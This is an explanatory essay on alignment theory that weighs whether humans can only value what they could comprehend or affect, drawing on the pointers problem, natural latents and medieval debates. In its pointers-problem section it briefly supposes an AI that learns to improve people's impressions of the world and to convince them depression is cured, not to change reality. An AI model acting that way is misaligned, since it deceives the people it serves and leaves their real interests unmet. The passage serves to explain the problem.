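# Whether humans can only care about things they could comprehend or affect

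## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

People prized diamonds long before anyone knew that diamond is a form of carbon. A jeweller of that time could tell a diamond from glass, cut it, sell it and grieve over its theft without knowing what it was made of. Perhaps the jeweller cared about the stone itself, whatever it might turn out to be, or perhaps only about the stone as a jeweller could understand it, as something hard and bright that keeps its shape and stays where one puts it.

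In April 2025, Q Home, a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment (the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue), defended a general version of the narrower answer in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Q Home wrote that, "by default", the only variables people care about are those that they "could (in principle) easily optimize or comprehend". This report calls this the restriction claim. On this view, the laws of physics may be arbitrarily complicated, but the behaviour of the things people care about may not. Q Home grants that some possible minds have values that break the claim, but holds that it is "a priori true for humans", meaning that people can know it by reflection rather than experiment, however wrong their beliefs about the world. Q Home gives two arguments for this, one about what it takes to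 want something and one about how human values arose.

The claim had a forerunner in *Half-baked idea*, which Q Home posted on 4 February 2025. The post asks how an AI that sees a room full of animals through a camera could learn to care about the animals and not their images on the screen. Its answer relies on the premise that people by default care only about objects they can "meaningfully" interact with in daily life. The post doesn't strictly define "meaningfully", but it sketches a criterion that people can optimise a variable if ordinary human activities, such as walking about, moving things at moderate speeds or staying in one spot, can steer it for long enough. The distance between a person and their bed meets this criterion because the person can walk to the bed, but the distance between two particular oxygen molecules probably doesn't.

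### The vocabulary

A variable is any feature of the world that can take different values, such as where a diamond is, how warm a room is, or whether a stranger is happy. A mind observes a few variables directly through its senses, like the brightness of a patch in the visual field, but it has to infer most of them. For example, the eyes take in light, and the mind infers a tree to explain some of that light. A latent variable is one that a mind infers from its senses and never observes directly.

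The usefulness of a latent variable does not prove that it corresponds to anything in the world. Demski (2021), in a follow-up to the post *The Pointers Problem*, gives the example of depression. People talk about depression as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is only a set of phenomena that strongly reinforce one another.

A world-model is a mind's or machine's internal representation of what exists and how it behaves, and an ontology is the kinds of things that a world-model treats as existing. A utility function assigns a number to each state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. The three depend on each other, as *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) shows with an artificial agent taught classical physics. The agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its programmers have defined temperature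 through the movement of atoms. If quantum theory replaces the agent's physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not include them at all. The utility function is still defined in terms of atoms, so the agent cannot apply it until something translates the goal into the new ontology.

"Care" also has two senses. People care about a thing intrinsically when they value it for its own sake, and instrumentally when they value it for what it brings about. The restriction claim makes sense only as a claim about intrinsic caring, and Q Home's picture of the world supports this reading. In that picture, everything people can optimise or comprehend forms a bubble, and the rest of the universe is "noise" around it. Q Home says people want to predict the noise because it might build up into a catastrophe, but don't care about its internal structure. So a person who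 pays for research into a baffling disease is not a counterexample, because that person wants people to stay well.

### Five things about a diamond

In the main illustration, Q Home asks which of five variables around one familiar object people are likely to care about. One is entanglement, a quantum link between particles that makes it impossible to describe each particle fully on its own.

| How likely people are to care | Variable | Q Home's reason |
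|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Diamonds, that is, the clouds of atoms that people call diamonds; also images of diamonds | Easiest to optimise and comprehend |
| Less likely | Individual atoms inside diamonds | Very small, so hard to interact with |
| Even less likely | Individual photons bouncing off diamonds | Very fast by human standards, though fairly comprehensible apart from their speed |
| Least likely | Entanglements between a diamond's atoms and those of other objects | The logic of the quantum world differs too much from that of everyday objects |

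The order agrees with common sense, but this is weak support for the claim. Q Home derived the order from the claim before remarking that it makes sense, and a rival view could yield much the same order. For example, someone who thinks people care about whole objects for their own sake would also rank diamonds above photons.

Diamonds and images of diamonds share the top place on the list, so the ranking alone doesn't show whether a person wants the stone or the sight of it. The thing in first place is a cloud of atoms. The jeweller who had never heard of atoms still counts as caring about it, because the list sorts things by how they behave, not by how people describe them.

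The order also depends on the creature doing the caring. *Half-baked idea* describes an imaginary video game where landscapes and objects are made of small coloured balls, light is made of particles, and a random-number generator keeps swapping balls around as the player moves. The player wants to push boxes to a certain place. Q Home thinks an AI that studied this world should conclude that the player's goal concerns structures of balls rather than single balls or light particles, because the player can control the structures much more simply by pushing and walking. This reasoning starts from what the player can do, so it also applies to our world, even though the physics is different.

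### What the qualifiers do

Nearly every word in Q Home's sentence weakens it, and several apparent counterexamples fail because they overlook one of those words.

The claim holds only "by default", so it allows exceptions. In February Q Home accepted that some people may have "special philosophical reasons" to care about an obscure variable that has no significant effect on the variables they can steer. The April post adds that something hard to comprehend can enter human values through a connection to something simpler. When a commenter asked about people who improve their own minds and so come to want ever more detailed things, Q Home replied that the principle only has to hold for the values people have now. These qualifications make the claim hard to refute with a single odd case, and a physicist who loves entanglement for its own sake would not be enough. An opponent has to find something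 that people commonly care about for its own sake and that fails the test of comprehensibility.

Because the claim says "could", it covers things people have never noticed. Q Home stresses the word in a footnote, pointing out that cave people could easily change the number of stone knives made of quantum waves by making more knives, without knowing that quantum waves exist. Likewise, a person could come to understand how a red-lipped batfish typically behaves, and this is true even of someone who never looks at one.

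Q Home does not explain "in principle" separately, but the phrase most naturally sets aside practical obstacles such as distance, expense and lack of time. It should not set aside the limits of the human mind, since a mind with no limits could comprehend anything and the claim would then exclude nothing. Q Home seems to agree, writing in the April post that something too hard to optimise or comprehend is unlikely to be part of current human values "even if currently humans have the means" to manage it. The standard is therefore roughly what a person can follow or do without aids such as a laboratory.

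The word "easily" makes the claim a matter of degree. A chair is easier to optimise and comprehend than a fly because it is larger and slower. It is also easier than the Empire State Building, which nobody can move or take in all at once in detail. Anger is easier than love because simple actions will provoke it. Q Home hopes to turn such comparisons into a ranking that a machine could compute, and sets no cutoff at which caring stops. The diamond list therefore describes what people are more and less likely to care about.

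The "or" in the April wording means that people need only be able to comprehend a thing or affect it. That covers the dead, and also the Moon, whose path across the sky people can follow but cannot change. The February wording, read strictly, excludes the Moon because nobody interacts with it in daily life. In a comment under that post, Q Home tried a version in between, about things people "can easily interact with in humanly comprehensible ways", which seems to require that people can both comprehend and affect them. The April wording is therefore the most permissive of the three.

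It is less clear how far apart the two conditions are. Through most of the April post, Q Home writes "optimize/comprehend" with a slash, as if it were one property. The sketch of a formal definition, which Q Home calls incomplete, also defines one condition using the other, since a variable counts as easy to optimise if its changes go along with changes in actions that are easy to comprehend.

### Four senses of "comprehend"

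The meaning of the claim depends more on the word "comprehend" than on any of the qualifiers. People use the word for at least four levels of understanding, each more demanding than the last: being able to think of a thing at all, following how it normally behaves, knowing its inner workings, and knowing its whole causal history, including why it exists.

Q Home uses "comprehend" to mean being able to follow a thing's normal behaviour. In the discussion below the post, Q Home explains "easy to comprehend" as "the thing behaves in a simple way most of the time", and rejects definitions that require knowing why the thing exists or tracing the whole causal chain behind it. Those definitions would make everything equally incomprehensible, so they would be useless for comparing things.

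A caveman's spear is a cloud of atoms. The caveman has no atomic theory, so he can think of the spear but not as a cloud of atoms, and he cannot explain why the shaft holds together. He also doesn't know the history of the material, including where its atoms came from. But he knows that the spear flies when he throws it, that the point goes into an animal, and that the shaft breaks under too much weight. According to Q Home, this is enough for him to comprehend the cloud of atoms, because the test concerns only the "functional behavior of a thing under normal circumstances".

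In this behavioural sense, the claim is much milder than it sounds. It allows people to care about things they don't understand scientifically, and diamonds, dogs and rivers all meet its condition. The current value of a random-number generator inside a video game fails it, because the value changes very fast and almost nothing the player does affects it. Q Home ranks this value as the thing a player is least likely to care about.

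The mildness weakens the argument, though. Q Home also defends the claim by saying that nobody can form a preference about something they cannot consider. But being able to consider a thing, the first achievement on the list, is different from being able to follow its behaviour. We can consider the random-number generator's current value even though we cannot follow its behaviour.

### Why alignment researchers ask

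Someone who wants a machine to serve human values has to specify what those values are about. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argued that this is harder than saying what is good or bad. Wentworth models a person as a simplified agent with a world-model containing variables *X*. The agent chooses the action *A* that maximises its expected utility, E[*u*(*X*) | do(*A*)]. Most of the variables in *X* are latent, meaning that the agent infers them rather than observing them directly. The utility function *u* takes inputs such as trees, cars and other people, and rarely the raw light that reaches the eye.

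The agent also wants those variables to actually have good values, not just to believe that they do. Suppose an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks the person to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that gets little attention, and none of the pictures shows it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. In other worlds, mass graves appear in news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may learn from these rankings that people prefer genocides to go unreported, and so learn to improve the person's impression of the world instead of the world itself.

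A person can even value the happiness of a stranger they will never meet, without ever finding out whether that stranger is happy. Wentworth explains that an agent with a limited brain could have such a value because it never has to work out its total utility, only how utility changes with the things its own actions influence. The agent need not even have thought of the stranger. One awkward result is that my behaviour cannot show whether I care about a stranger if none of my choices affects them.

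The restriction claim allows for a person who cares about a stranger forever out of reach. Not knowing the value of a variable is different from not comprehending the variable. A stranger's happiness depends on much the same things as a neighbour's, such as good company and toothache, so anyone who can comprehend one could comprehend the other, which is all that "could" and "in principle" require. This case is harder to reconcile with the February wording, unless that wording means only that people can interact with strangers as a kind of thing and not with each of them.

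Someone may want ghosts to be happy in reality, not just in the imagination of the living. People can easily comprehend a ghost's happiness because they model it on their own. But if there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to that happiness, and it is unclear what an AI should do for this person. So even if humans can only care about things they could comprehend or affect, the things they care about may not exist.

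Demski makes the case harder, because one might answer that ghosts who don't exist can't suffer, so there is nothing to worry about. In the harder case, a person tries in everything to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and explains honesty, diligence and the ban on killing relatives as ways of pleasing them. On learning that there are no ghosts, this person might keep the rules and drop the explanation. Or they might drop the rules too, and still value physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might go through their old values one by one and ask which of them the belief in ghosts had distorted. They might not trust their own first reaction, and an AI that took it for their true values would be making a mistake.

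An AI that wants to help a human and relies on the human's world-model inherits the human's errors and predicts badly. If it uses its own, better model instead, that model may lack the variables that human values refer to. Demski imagines an AI that understands in detail all the linked phenomena behind depression but has no single variable for depression. It would be a disaster if such an AI settled for convincing people that depression had been cured.

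A goal defined in an old model of the world can sometimes be translated into a new one. In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to be at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. De Blanc's method looks for a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's states that makes the two models predict each other's behaviour as closely as possible. It then applies the old utility function *U* to the translated state, giving *U*(φ(state)). A simple search program found a map that gives the new right-hand end a utility of 1 and every other position 0, as one would hope. De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

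*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which translation is certain to work. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable accounts for everything the two observations have in common, so the observations are independent once its value is fixed. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if either observation alone is enough to work hers out. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is such a variable, because it can be worked out from any large chunk of the gas and accounts for whatever distant chunks share. The result is robust to small errors in the conditions. Wentworth and Lorell also think that concepts largely converge in practice, and point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples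 and that neural networks appear to contain many concepts people can recognise.

Temperature is very different from friendship, however. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) objects that Wentworth and Lorell repeatedly use gases, dogs and trees as examples and very rarely discuss anything like loyalty, beauty or goodness, which much of the argument about human values concerns. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth calls the work on natural latents a major foothold but says much work remains. As of August 2026, *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes* still listed the pointers problem under value learning.

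Q Home offers the restriction claim as a way around some of this. The usual hope is that many kinds of mind will arrive at the same concepts, so that an AI will already have a variable for "diamond" and people need only find it. Q Home thinks the search can succeed even if the AI has different concepts. If people care only about things whose behaviour is simple by human standards, then whatever a human concept refers to should have a fairly simple definition, and an AI could look for it among simple variables without sharing the concept.

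## The argument that no one can want what they know nothing about

If Q Home's first argument for the restriction claim works, it needs no evidence about people at all. When a commenter on the April post objected that people do value things they never fully comprehend, Q Home answered that the claim cannot be false, as a matter of logic. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. To have a preference about something, a person must be able to consider it.
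2. A person cannot consider what they cannot comprehend.
3. So no one has preferences about what they cannot comprehend.

Q Home's reply states the first premise and the conclusion. It leaves out the second premise, which is needed to connect considering a thing with comprehending it. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

The first premise is very old. Philosophers and theologians have argued for centuries about how much a person has to know about a thing before they can want it, and their answers bear directly on the second premise.

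### Augustine's student

Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, first stated the argument in full in the early fifth century. In *On the Trinity (Book X)* he starts from the principle that no one can love a thing of which he is "wholly ignorant", and then considers an apparent exception, students who love subjects they have not yet learned. They would have no need to study a subject they already knew, yet by his principle they must know something about it to love it.

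Augustine answers that a student always knows something about what he wants to learn. Nobody would take the trouble to study rhetoric without knowing that it is the science of speaking. A man who cannot read may hear of a skill that lets people silently write down their words and send them to someone far away, who takes them in by eye instead of by ear. If he then sees someone do it and longs to learn, he wants a result he already understands. People can also love a good man whose face they have never seen, because they know what the virtues are.

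His most difficult example is a single word. Someone hears *temetum*, an obsolete Latin word for wine, and wants to know what it means. He already has the sound, all three syllables of it, so he can't be looking for that. He doesn't have the meaning, so by Augustine's principle he can't love that either. But he must know one more thing, which is that the sound is a sign. If he took it for mere noise, he would look no further. (What he really loves, according to Augustine, is something he knows already, namely the good of understanding other people's words.)

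The man knows so little that he cannot tell whether *temetum* is a drink, a tool or a disease, and can think of its meaning only as "whatever this word stands for". Augustine's principle still allows him to seek that meaning, because the word "wholly" excludes only people who know nothing about the thing. The restriction claim is much stricter, because it requires that a person could understand how the thing behaves.

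Augustine also distinguishes loving to know unknown things from loving the unknown things themselves, and says only the first is possible. He says a person who wants to know everything is better described as hating unknown things, because they want nothing to be unknown. He anticipates the objection that no one can hate what they don't know either, and accepts it. His principle therefore covers aversions as well as desires, as Q Home's first premise does.

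### Aquinas on loving more than one knows

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition) that knowledge is a cause of love. He reasoned that love is directed at what is good, but a good thing can move someone's desire only "as apprehended", meaning that the person must have become aware of it in some way. He cited Augustine's principle in support.

He then considers the objection that people in this life can love God as he is in himself but cannot know him that way. Their love seems to go further than their knowledge, which should be impossible if love depends on knowledge.

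Aquinas replies that a person can love a thing perfectly without knowing it perfectly. Reason works by taking things apart and comparing them, so perfect knowledge of a thing requires knowing each of its "parts, powers, and properties" distinctly. Desire is directed at the thing as it is in itself, without taking it apart, so perfect love does not require such detailed knowledge. Some people, for example, love rhetoric knowing only that it enables a person to persuade others.

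This reply keeps a much weaker version of the principle. Aquinas requires only that the lover know the thing "in some respect", and his examples include knowing it in general, knowing one of its effects, and having heard people praise it. If we replace "comprehend" with "apprehend in some respect" in the argument above, the conclusion is only that no one has preferences about things they have not apprehended in any respect. God easily meets that condition, even though Aquinas thought no human mind could comprehend God.

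The reply also shows that knowledge could play two parts in wanting. People might need to know something of a thing before they can want it, or they might want in it only what they know. Aquinas accepts the first and denies the second. In another article of the same work, *Whether by Charity God is to be Loved on Account of Himself*, he discusses Pope Gregory the Great's remark that the soul learns to love the unknown from the things it knows. Aquinas says that familiar things dispose people to love God but are not the reason they love him. He compares this to friendship, where a man's favours may lead us to love him, but once we do, we love him for his virtue, not for the favours.

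Aquinas may be wrong about how people's affections work, but his position is logically consistent. If it is possible to want a thing itself after learning only a little about it, the restriction claim is not a truth of logic.

Aquinas also addresses the other half of the claim, which concerns what people can affect. Augustine had observed that people study most eagerly what they have some hope of mastering. Hardly anyone hopes to learn every language, so most people study their own language. He thought that someone with no hope of reaching a goal loves it half-heartedly or not at all, however clearly he sees its excellence. This is close to Q Home's view that people are less likely to care about things they cannot steer. Aquinas answers that hope can cause or increase love, but that people hope only for a good they already love. If he is right, the prospect of success makes people want a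 thing more, but it cannot be what makes wanting possible.

The scholastic philosophers of the medieval universities expressed this principle in the maxim *nihil volitum nisi praecognitum*, or "nothing willed unless first known". De Wulf, in *History of Medieval Philosophy*, calls it a great law of the entire life of desire. He reports that the scholastics disagreed about whether the intellect or the will ranked higher, but that both sides accepted the maxim without reservation. Their agreement supports the first premise of Q Home's argument, provided that to "consider" something requires as little knowledge of it as Augustine and Aquinas required for wanting it.

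### Love without thought

A few mystics disagreed. Hugh of Balma, a thirteenth-century Carthusian monk, taught that at the height of prayer love carries the soul to God "without any cogitation leading the way or keeping it company". Dillard (2022), in *Divine Audacity*, shows that Hugh raises Augustine's principle as an objection to his own view and tries to answer it.

Hugh still gives thought a role. The soul begins by recalling its sins and asking forgiveness, then meditates on scripture, including the seven petitions of the Lord's Prayer. Thinking stops only after this. Hugh compares it to the wooden framework that holds up the stones of a bridge during building and is taken away once the bridge can stand alone. The union with God then leaves some knowledge in the soul.

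Martin (1995), in *Trinitarian and Mystical Receptivity*, explains why Hugh believed that this last step could happen without thought. In the earlier steps, a person's own efforts work together with God's grace, but in the last step grace works alone. God draws the soul to himself, so it does not need an idea to find its way to him. Hugh therefore reverses the usual order, in which knowing God comes before loving him, and holds that people come to know God through "flaming gasps of unitive love".

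Hugh also had a reason for wanting thought out of the way. He complained that respected religious men of his day filled themselves with proofs and made idols of them. If all people's ideas of God are too small, then a love that follows such an idea may attach to the idea instead of God. The same worry applies to anything people cannot comprehend, so it deserves an answer even from those who do not share Hugh's religion.

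Dillard finds the bridge analogy unconvincing because the framework and the finished bridge share a design, without which either would be a heap of materials. If the framework stands for the soul's thoughts, the design stands for what those thoughts are about, and the design remains after the builders remove the wooden framework.

A more basic difficulty is explaining what makes a surge of feeling love for God rather than for something else or for nothing. Hugh compares the soul to a wick that bursts into flame. But the midday sun, an open flame or a red-hot poker could each light a wick, and no one could tell from the burning wick which of them did. Another scholar of Hugh, Harald Walach, suggests that love might work like a sense with God as its object. Someone who cannot tell whether they see an elephant or a distant hill still cannot doubt that they are seeing something. Dillard answers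 that even this person judges that the thing seems large, grey and bulky, and so already applies concepts to it.

Hugh's other comparison is with a stone, which falls towards the centre of the earth by its own weight, without thought. Aquinas had already allowed that things without minds have a "natural love", but held that the knowledge behind it belongs to their creator. So a stone can move towards something without preferring it. If God draws a soul upwards in the same way, the soul's movement towards God does not show that anyone can prefer what they cannot consider.

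Even if Hugh is right about what happens at the moment of union, his account does not refute the first premise, which requires only that a person be able to consider the thing. A monk who has spent years meditating on the Lord's Prayer can consider God, whether or not he is doing so at that moment.

### The dispute at Tegernsee

Two centuries later the question came up again at Tegernsee, a Benedictine monastery in Bavaria. In 1452 its abbot, Kaspar Ayndorffer, wrote to ask Nicholas of Cusa, a cardinal and philosopher, whether a devout soul could reach God through feeling alone, with no thought beforehand or at the time. Vansteenberghe (1915) published their letters in *Autour de la docte ignorance*.

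Cusa replied on 22 September 1452 that people can love only what seems good to them, so their love always contains some knowledge of the good, even if they do not know what the thing they love is. He thought love must also contain some ignorance, because a spirit that had completely grasped what it loved would stop moving towards it. He called this combination "learned ignorance".

Vincent, a Carthusian monk at Aggsbach in Austria, took Hugh's side in a treatise of June 1453. Much of the argument was over a line in which an early Christian author, writing under the name of Dionysius, tells a disciple to rise towards God "unknowingly". Vincent took this to mean that feeling rises without help from the intellect. Like Hugh, he thought that concepts get in the way, because thinking of God as good, true, one or infinite already limits God.

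In September 1453 Cusa answered that nobody loves or finds what is wholly unknown, and that anyone who did come across it would not recognise it. He thought a person who gave up understanding altogether would be easy to deceive, since they might find something else and take it for God. In a letter of February 1454 he illustrated this with a hound that hunts a hare although it has never seen one. The hound must have some impression of hares in its nature, because otherwise it could not tell when it had found one and its running would be pointless.

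Bernard of Waging, the prior of Tegernsee, preferred the example of a blind dog, which, he wrote to Cusa, can scent its prey without seeing or knowing it. Bernard wanted a compromise in which love needs no actual thought before or alongside it but cannot last in a human mind without some knowledge of God. His example suits this compromise better than it suits Vincent's view, because the dog learns something about its prey from the scent.

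Neither of the main opponents spoke from experience. Cusa told the abbot that he had not yet tasted the sweetness of God, and he later pointed out that Vincent, by his own account, had not experienced the ascent he described. We also cannot learn much from counting their supporters. Ziebart (2015), in *Laying Siege to the Wall of Paradise*, argues that Vincent had considerably more support than historians usually admit, but traces this partly to church politics and a general dislike of scholasticism. Both sides could even cite Augustine, who also held, according to *The Cloud of Unknowing, Introduction*, that the best experience of God lies in love and not in knowledge.

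Cusa's longest answer to the monks was *De visione Dei*, a book he wrote in 1453 and sent with a painting of a face whose eyes seem to follow the viewer. Hollingsworth (2013) describes the accompanying exercise in *The Second-Person Perspective*. The monks stand in a half-circle, and each finds the face looking at him alone. Then two monks walk in opposite directions. Each sees the eyes follow him and has to learn from the other that they followed both. Neither can imagine a fixed gaze moving in two directions at once, but each believes the other's report.

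For Cusa, God was like this on a much larger scale. In a passage Vansteenberghe quotes from the book, Cusa writes that the mind is satisfied by what it knows it will never finish understanding, and not by what it understands or what it does not understand at all. In the same way, a person is happier to find a treasure too large to count than one with a limit. Cusa firmly accepted Augustine's principle, but he did not think it confined people to wanting what they can comprehend. He thought people want God partly because God is beyond comprehension.

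### Two meanings of the second premise

The first premise is therefore fairly sound, as long as being able to consider something requires knowing no more about it than Augustine's man knew about *temetum*. The argument then depends on the premise that people cannot consider what they cannot comprehend. Two of the senses of "comprehend" already distinguished matter here.

If comprehending a thing just means being able to think of it, then the second premise is true by definition and the conclusion follows. But the conclusion then excludes almost nothing. Someone looking at a closed box can think of its contents as "whatever is in that box", and can even prefer that any animal inside not be in pain.

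All five variables in Q Home's diamond illustration pass this test too, including the entanglements, because anyone who has read the list can think of them. So this version of the claim gives no reason to rank diamonds above entanglements. It excludes only things a person cannot pick out by any description. Nobody could give an example from their own case, because doing so would pick the thing out, but we can find examples in other people's cases. A Stone Age hunter, for instance, presumably had no views about mortgage rates. This limits human values very little, and an AI designer could do little with it.

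If "comprehend" has Q Home's own, behavioural sense, the conclusion excludes a great deal, including the entanglements. This is the version that might help someone who wants to tell a machine what human values are about. But its second premise is false, as we saw from the example of the random-number generator in Q Home's video game.

People can have preferences even about things whose behaviour they cannot follow. Someone watching a lottery draw may have a trivial, and perhaps not very sensible, hope that the number of their birthday comes up, even though they have nothing at stake. The draw is about as hard to follow or influence as a random-number generator.

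So the argument works only if "comprehend" changes meaning partway through. Q Home needs the weak sense to say that the claim cannot be false, and the strong sense to say that it is informative about what people value.

Cusa's hound suggests an intermediate sense of "comprehend", in which a person comprehends a thing if they would recognise it on finding it. This requires more than being able to think of the thing. Even if wanting requires this much, which some people would deny, the argument does not establish the restriction claim, because the person watching the lottery will recognise their birthday number when it appears but still cannot follow how the draw behaves.

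To reach the strong conclusion, Q Home needs a further premise, such as this one:

*When people care about a thing for its own sake, they care only about those of its features whose normal behaviour they could follow.*

This premise makes it irrelevant that people can think about the contents of a box or the result of a lottery, because it implies that they will care only about the parts they could comprehend in the behavioural sense.

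The new premise is nearly the same as the restriction claim, so it cannot be evidence for that claim. The premise isn't a truth of logic either, because Aquinas denied it without contradicting himself. Vincent would probably have accepted something like it. He thought that a love guided by concepts could reach only as far as the concepts did, so he wanted a love without them. Q Home similarly connects caring with comprehending but draws the opposite lesson, that people do not care about what they cannot comprehend.

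The premise might still happen to be true of human beings. That would fit the words "by default" better, since a law of logic has no exceptions. But Q Home would then have to defend it with facts about people, most obviously facts about how they came to have their values.

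## The argument from how human values arose

Q Home's other argument does appeal to facts about people. In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* it has three steps:

1. In the past, people could not optimise or comprehend things that were too hard for them, so those things could not become human values.
2. New values always grow out of old ones. If people start to care about something hard to comprehend, it is because that thing resembles something easier.
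3. So a thing that is hard to optimise or comprehend is unlikely to be a human value now, unless it has a connection to something simpler.

Q Home, for example, cares about subtle pleasures because they resemble simpler ones, and about complex notions of fairness and freedom because they resemble simple ones. Prehistoric people already valued friendship, love and adventure, and Q Home thinks they could easily have lived very moral lives if they had avoided violence. On this view, giant advances in knowledge and technology have not changed human values much since then. People want fairly simple lives, and pursuing very complex things would make their lives chaotic and unpleasant.

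The reasoning resembles a proof by induction. If the earliest values concerned simple things, and every later value stayed close to an earlier one, then today's values should still be close to those simple things. Q Home expects the same of any agent whose intelligence and values develop gradually and who never completely abandons its past values.

As it stands, though, the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. It treats the fact that our ancestors could not comprehend or optimise something as proof that they could not value it. This is the restriction claim applied to ancestors, and anyone who doubts that claim about people today will doubt it about ancestors too. Q Home therefore needs independent evidence that the earliest values were simple.

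The exemption at the end of the third step is also very wide. Q Home says that every hard thing people care about resembles something easier, and a resemblance is surely a connection. If so, the conclusion rules out nothing that people actually care about. It describes how people come to value difficult things but doesn't limit how difficult those things can be.

### Where the first values came from

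Q Home cites two essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, to support the view that human values arose from limits on brainpower. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, traces how eating a nut today leads a male squirrel to have more offspring months later. The squirrel digests the nut, stores some of it as fat, lives off the fat through the winter, mates, and passes half his genes to each of his young. No squirrel can reason through this chain, but squirrels with an appetite for nuts still left more descendants, so the appetite spread.

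A squirrel also has to learn things within its own lifetime, such as where the nut trees are, which requires a reward soon after the act. It would learn far too slowly if it had to wait to see which meals led to more offspring, so animals evolved to find calories rewarding. Similarly, a bird learns to fly by noticing which wingbeats make it lurch, rather than which ones lead to more eggs. Yudkowsky concludes that animals learn only from short-term consequences that their brains "can quickly observe and easily learn from".

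In a companion essay, *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why people don't simply want to spread their genes. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly a creature's success in passing on its genes, both directly and through relatives. Nobody had an explicit concept of this before the twentieth century. By the time our ancestors could reason about distant consequences, they already found food, sex, alliances and much else rewarding, and they used this new ability to get more of them. As a result, people love chocolate and invented condoms, which let them have sex without passing on their genes.

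Fitness, the variable that mattered most in human evolution, never became a common human value, which is good evidence for Q Home's starting point. It also supports Q Home's view that new understanding does not by itself create new values, since biologists who understand fitness well seldom try to maximise their own. But Yudkowsky treats the limits of early brains as only part of the explanation. His main explanation is that natural selection works through small changes, so it could not quickly replace a whole system of rewards with a single goal.

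Yudkowsky also describes a different limit from Q Home's. A reward has to be quick to detect, but an animal can detect calories without comprehending digestion. Yudkowsky says the tastes people evolved include novelty, complexity and challenge, which draw people towards things they don't yet understand. These essays therefore imply that values began with what animals could detect and learn from, but leave open whether people can value things they don't comprehend.

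### How a brain comes to value what it learns

People care about many things that they learn about only after birth, and researchers disagree about how they come to do so. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that genes cannot directly make people care about such things. The brain builds its concepts from experience, so no gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent death or family. Genes could wire a reward to something the senses pick up in a fixed place, such as a cute face on the retina, but not to the thought of a relative. For example, the brains of people blind from birth organise themselves very differently, so a gene that relied on where sighted people's brains represent other people would miss the right place in theirs. By October 2024, Turner had become less confident and put the chance that genes do reach several thoughts of this kind at 30%, up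 from under 4%.

If Turner is right, what people inherit is simple and close to the senses, as Q Home's argument requires. But this is a limit on what genes can specify, and people may learn to value much more.

Turner and Quintin Pope later proposed a theory of that learning. CHAI, a research centre where Turner worked, summarised it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). According to the summary, human values are "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. When a friend smiles, a person's reward system responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. In time the person develops a lasting tendency to seek the friend's company.

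Q Home restates much of shard theory as the view that learners first come to value things that are easy to optimise or comprehend. This may be true of infants, but the mechanism requires only a thought that reward can strengthen. A person can think of a friend without being able to understand the friend's mind, so shard theory limits values to what people can learn to think about.

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has a more detailed account of how learned concepts connect to inborn rewards. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns (including the cortex and striatum) and a part whose logic the genes specify (including the hypothalamus and brainstem). The second part produces rewards and reflexes but has hardly any concepts. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay about Byrnes's theory,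 gives the example of someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. Much of the shame comes from the second part, even though it has no concept of a scientist.

Byrnes's solution is that the learning part contains circuits, called Thought Assessors, that learn to predict what the inborn part is about to do. Laughter is one of the best-developed examples. A baby laughs by instinct when it detects a little danger but is basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. Its brain learns to recognise such situations, including increasingly abstract ones as it grows up, until the adult laughs at an awkward remark.

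This is close to what Q Home describes, because new reactions branch off from old ones. But the brain only has to learn a pattern and connect it to an inborn reaction, so this theory also limits values to what people can learn. There is still little evidence for it. Asterisk cites a 2023 mouse study that found a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types in the regions Byrnes regards as inborn, but says the details of the theory are far from validated.

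Experiments on animals test more directly whether new values grow out of old ones. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) reviews research on how neutral things become ends in themselves. In one experiment, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats stop valuing the sugar water by pairing it with a chemical that made them sick. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue, so Rigoli concludes that they had come to want the cue for itself.

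In another experiment, animals learned that a visual cue came before food, and then that a tone came before the cue. When the experimenters devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the cue but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli infers that the tone's value had become independent of the food's, though no one has tested whether animals in this position would work to hear the tone.

Both experiments support the view that new ends grow out of old ones, though by pairing rather than resemblance. A tone doesn't resemble a visual cue, and neither resembles food. This is a problem for Q Home because resemblance would keep new values close to old ones, whereas pairing can join any two things that occur together. Rigoli adds that people also acquire ends by imitating what they see others pursue. But cues and tones are very easy to follow, so these experiments don't show that an animal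 can come to value something it cannot follow.

A study of people gives Q Home more support. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2026), Molinaro and Collins had participants learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some rounds a correct answer earned a point, and in others it produced an abstract image that the experimenters had just labelled as the goal. The 54 participants in the first experiment could learn from these arbitrary goals, but less well than from points. They did worse as the number of different goal images in a round rose from one to four.

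The second experiment had 51 participants and used geometric figures as goals. Sometimes a single feature identified all the goals, for example when every goal figure was a solid shape. At other times people had to combine shape, colour and filling to identify them. People learned better with the simple rule (95% confidence interval: 3 to 13 percentage points).

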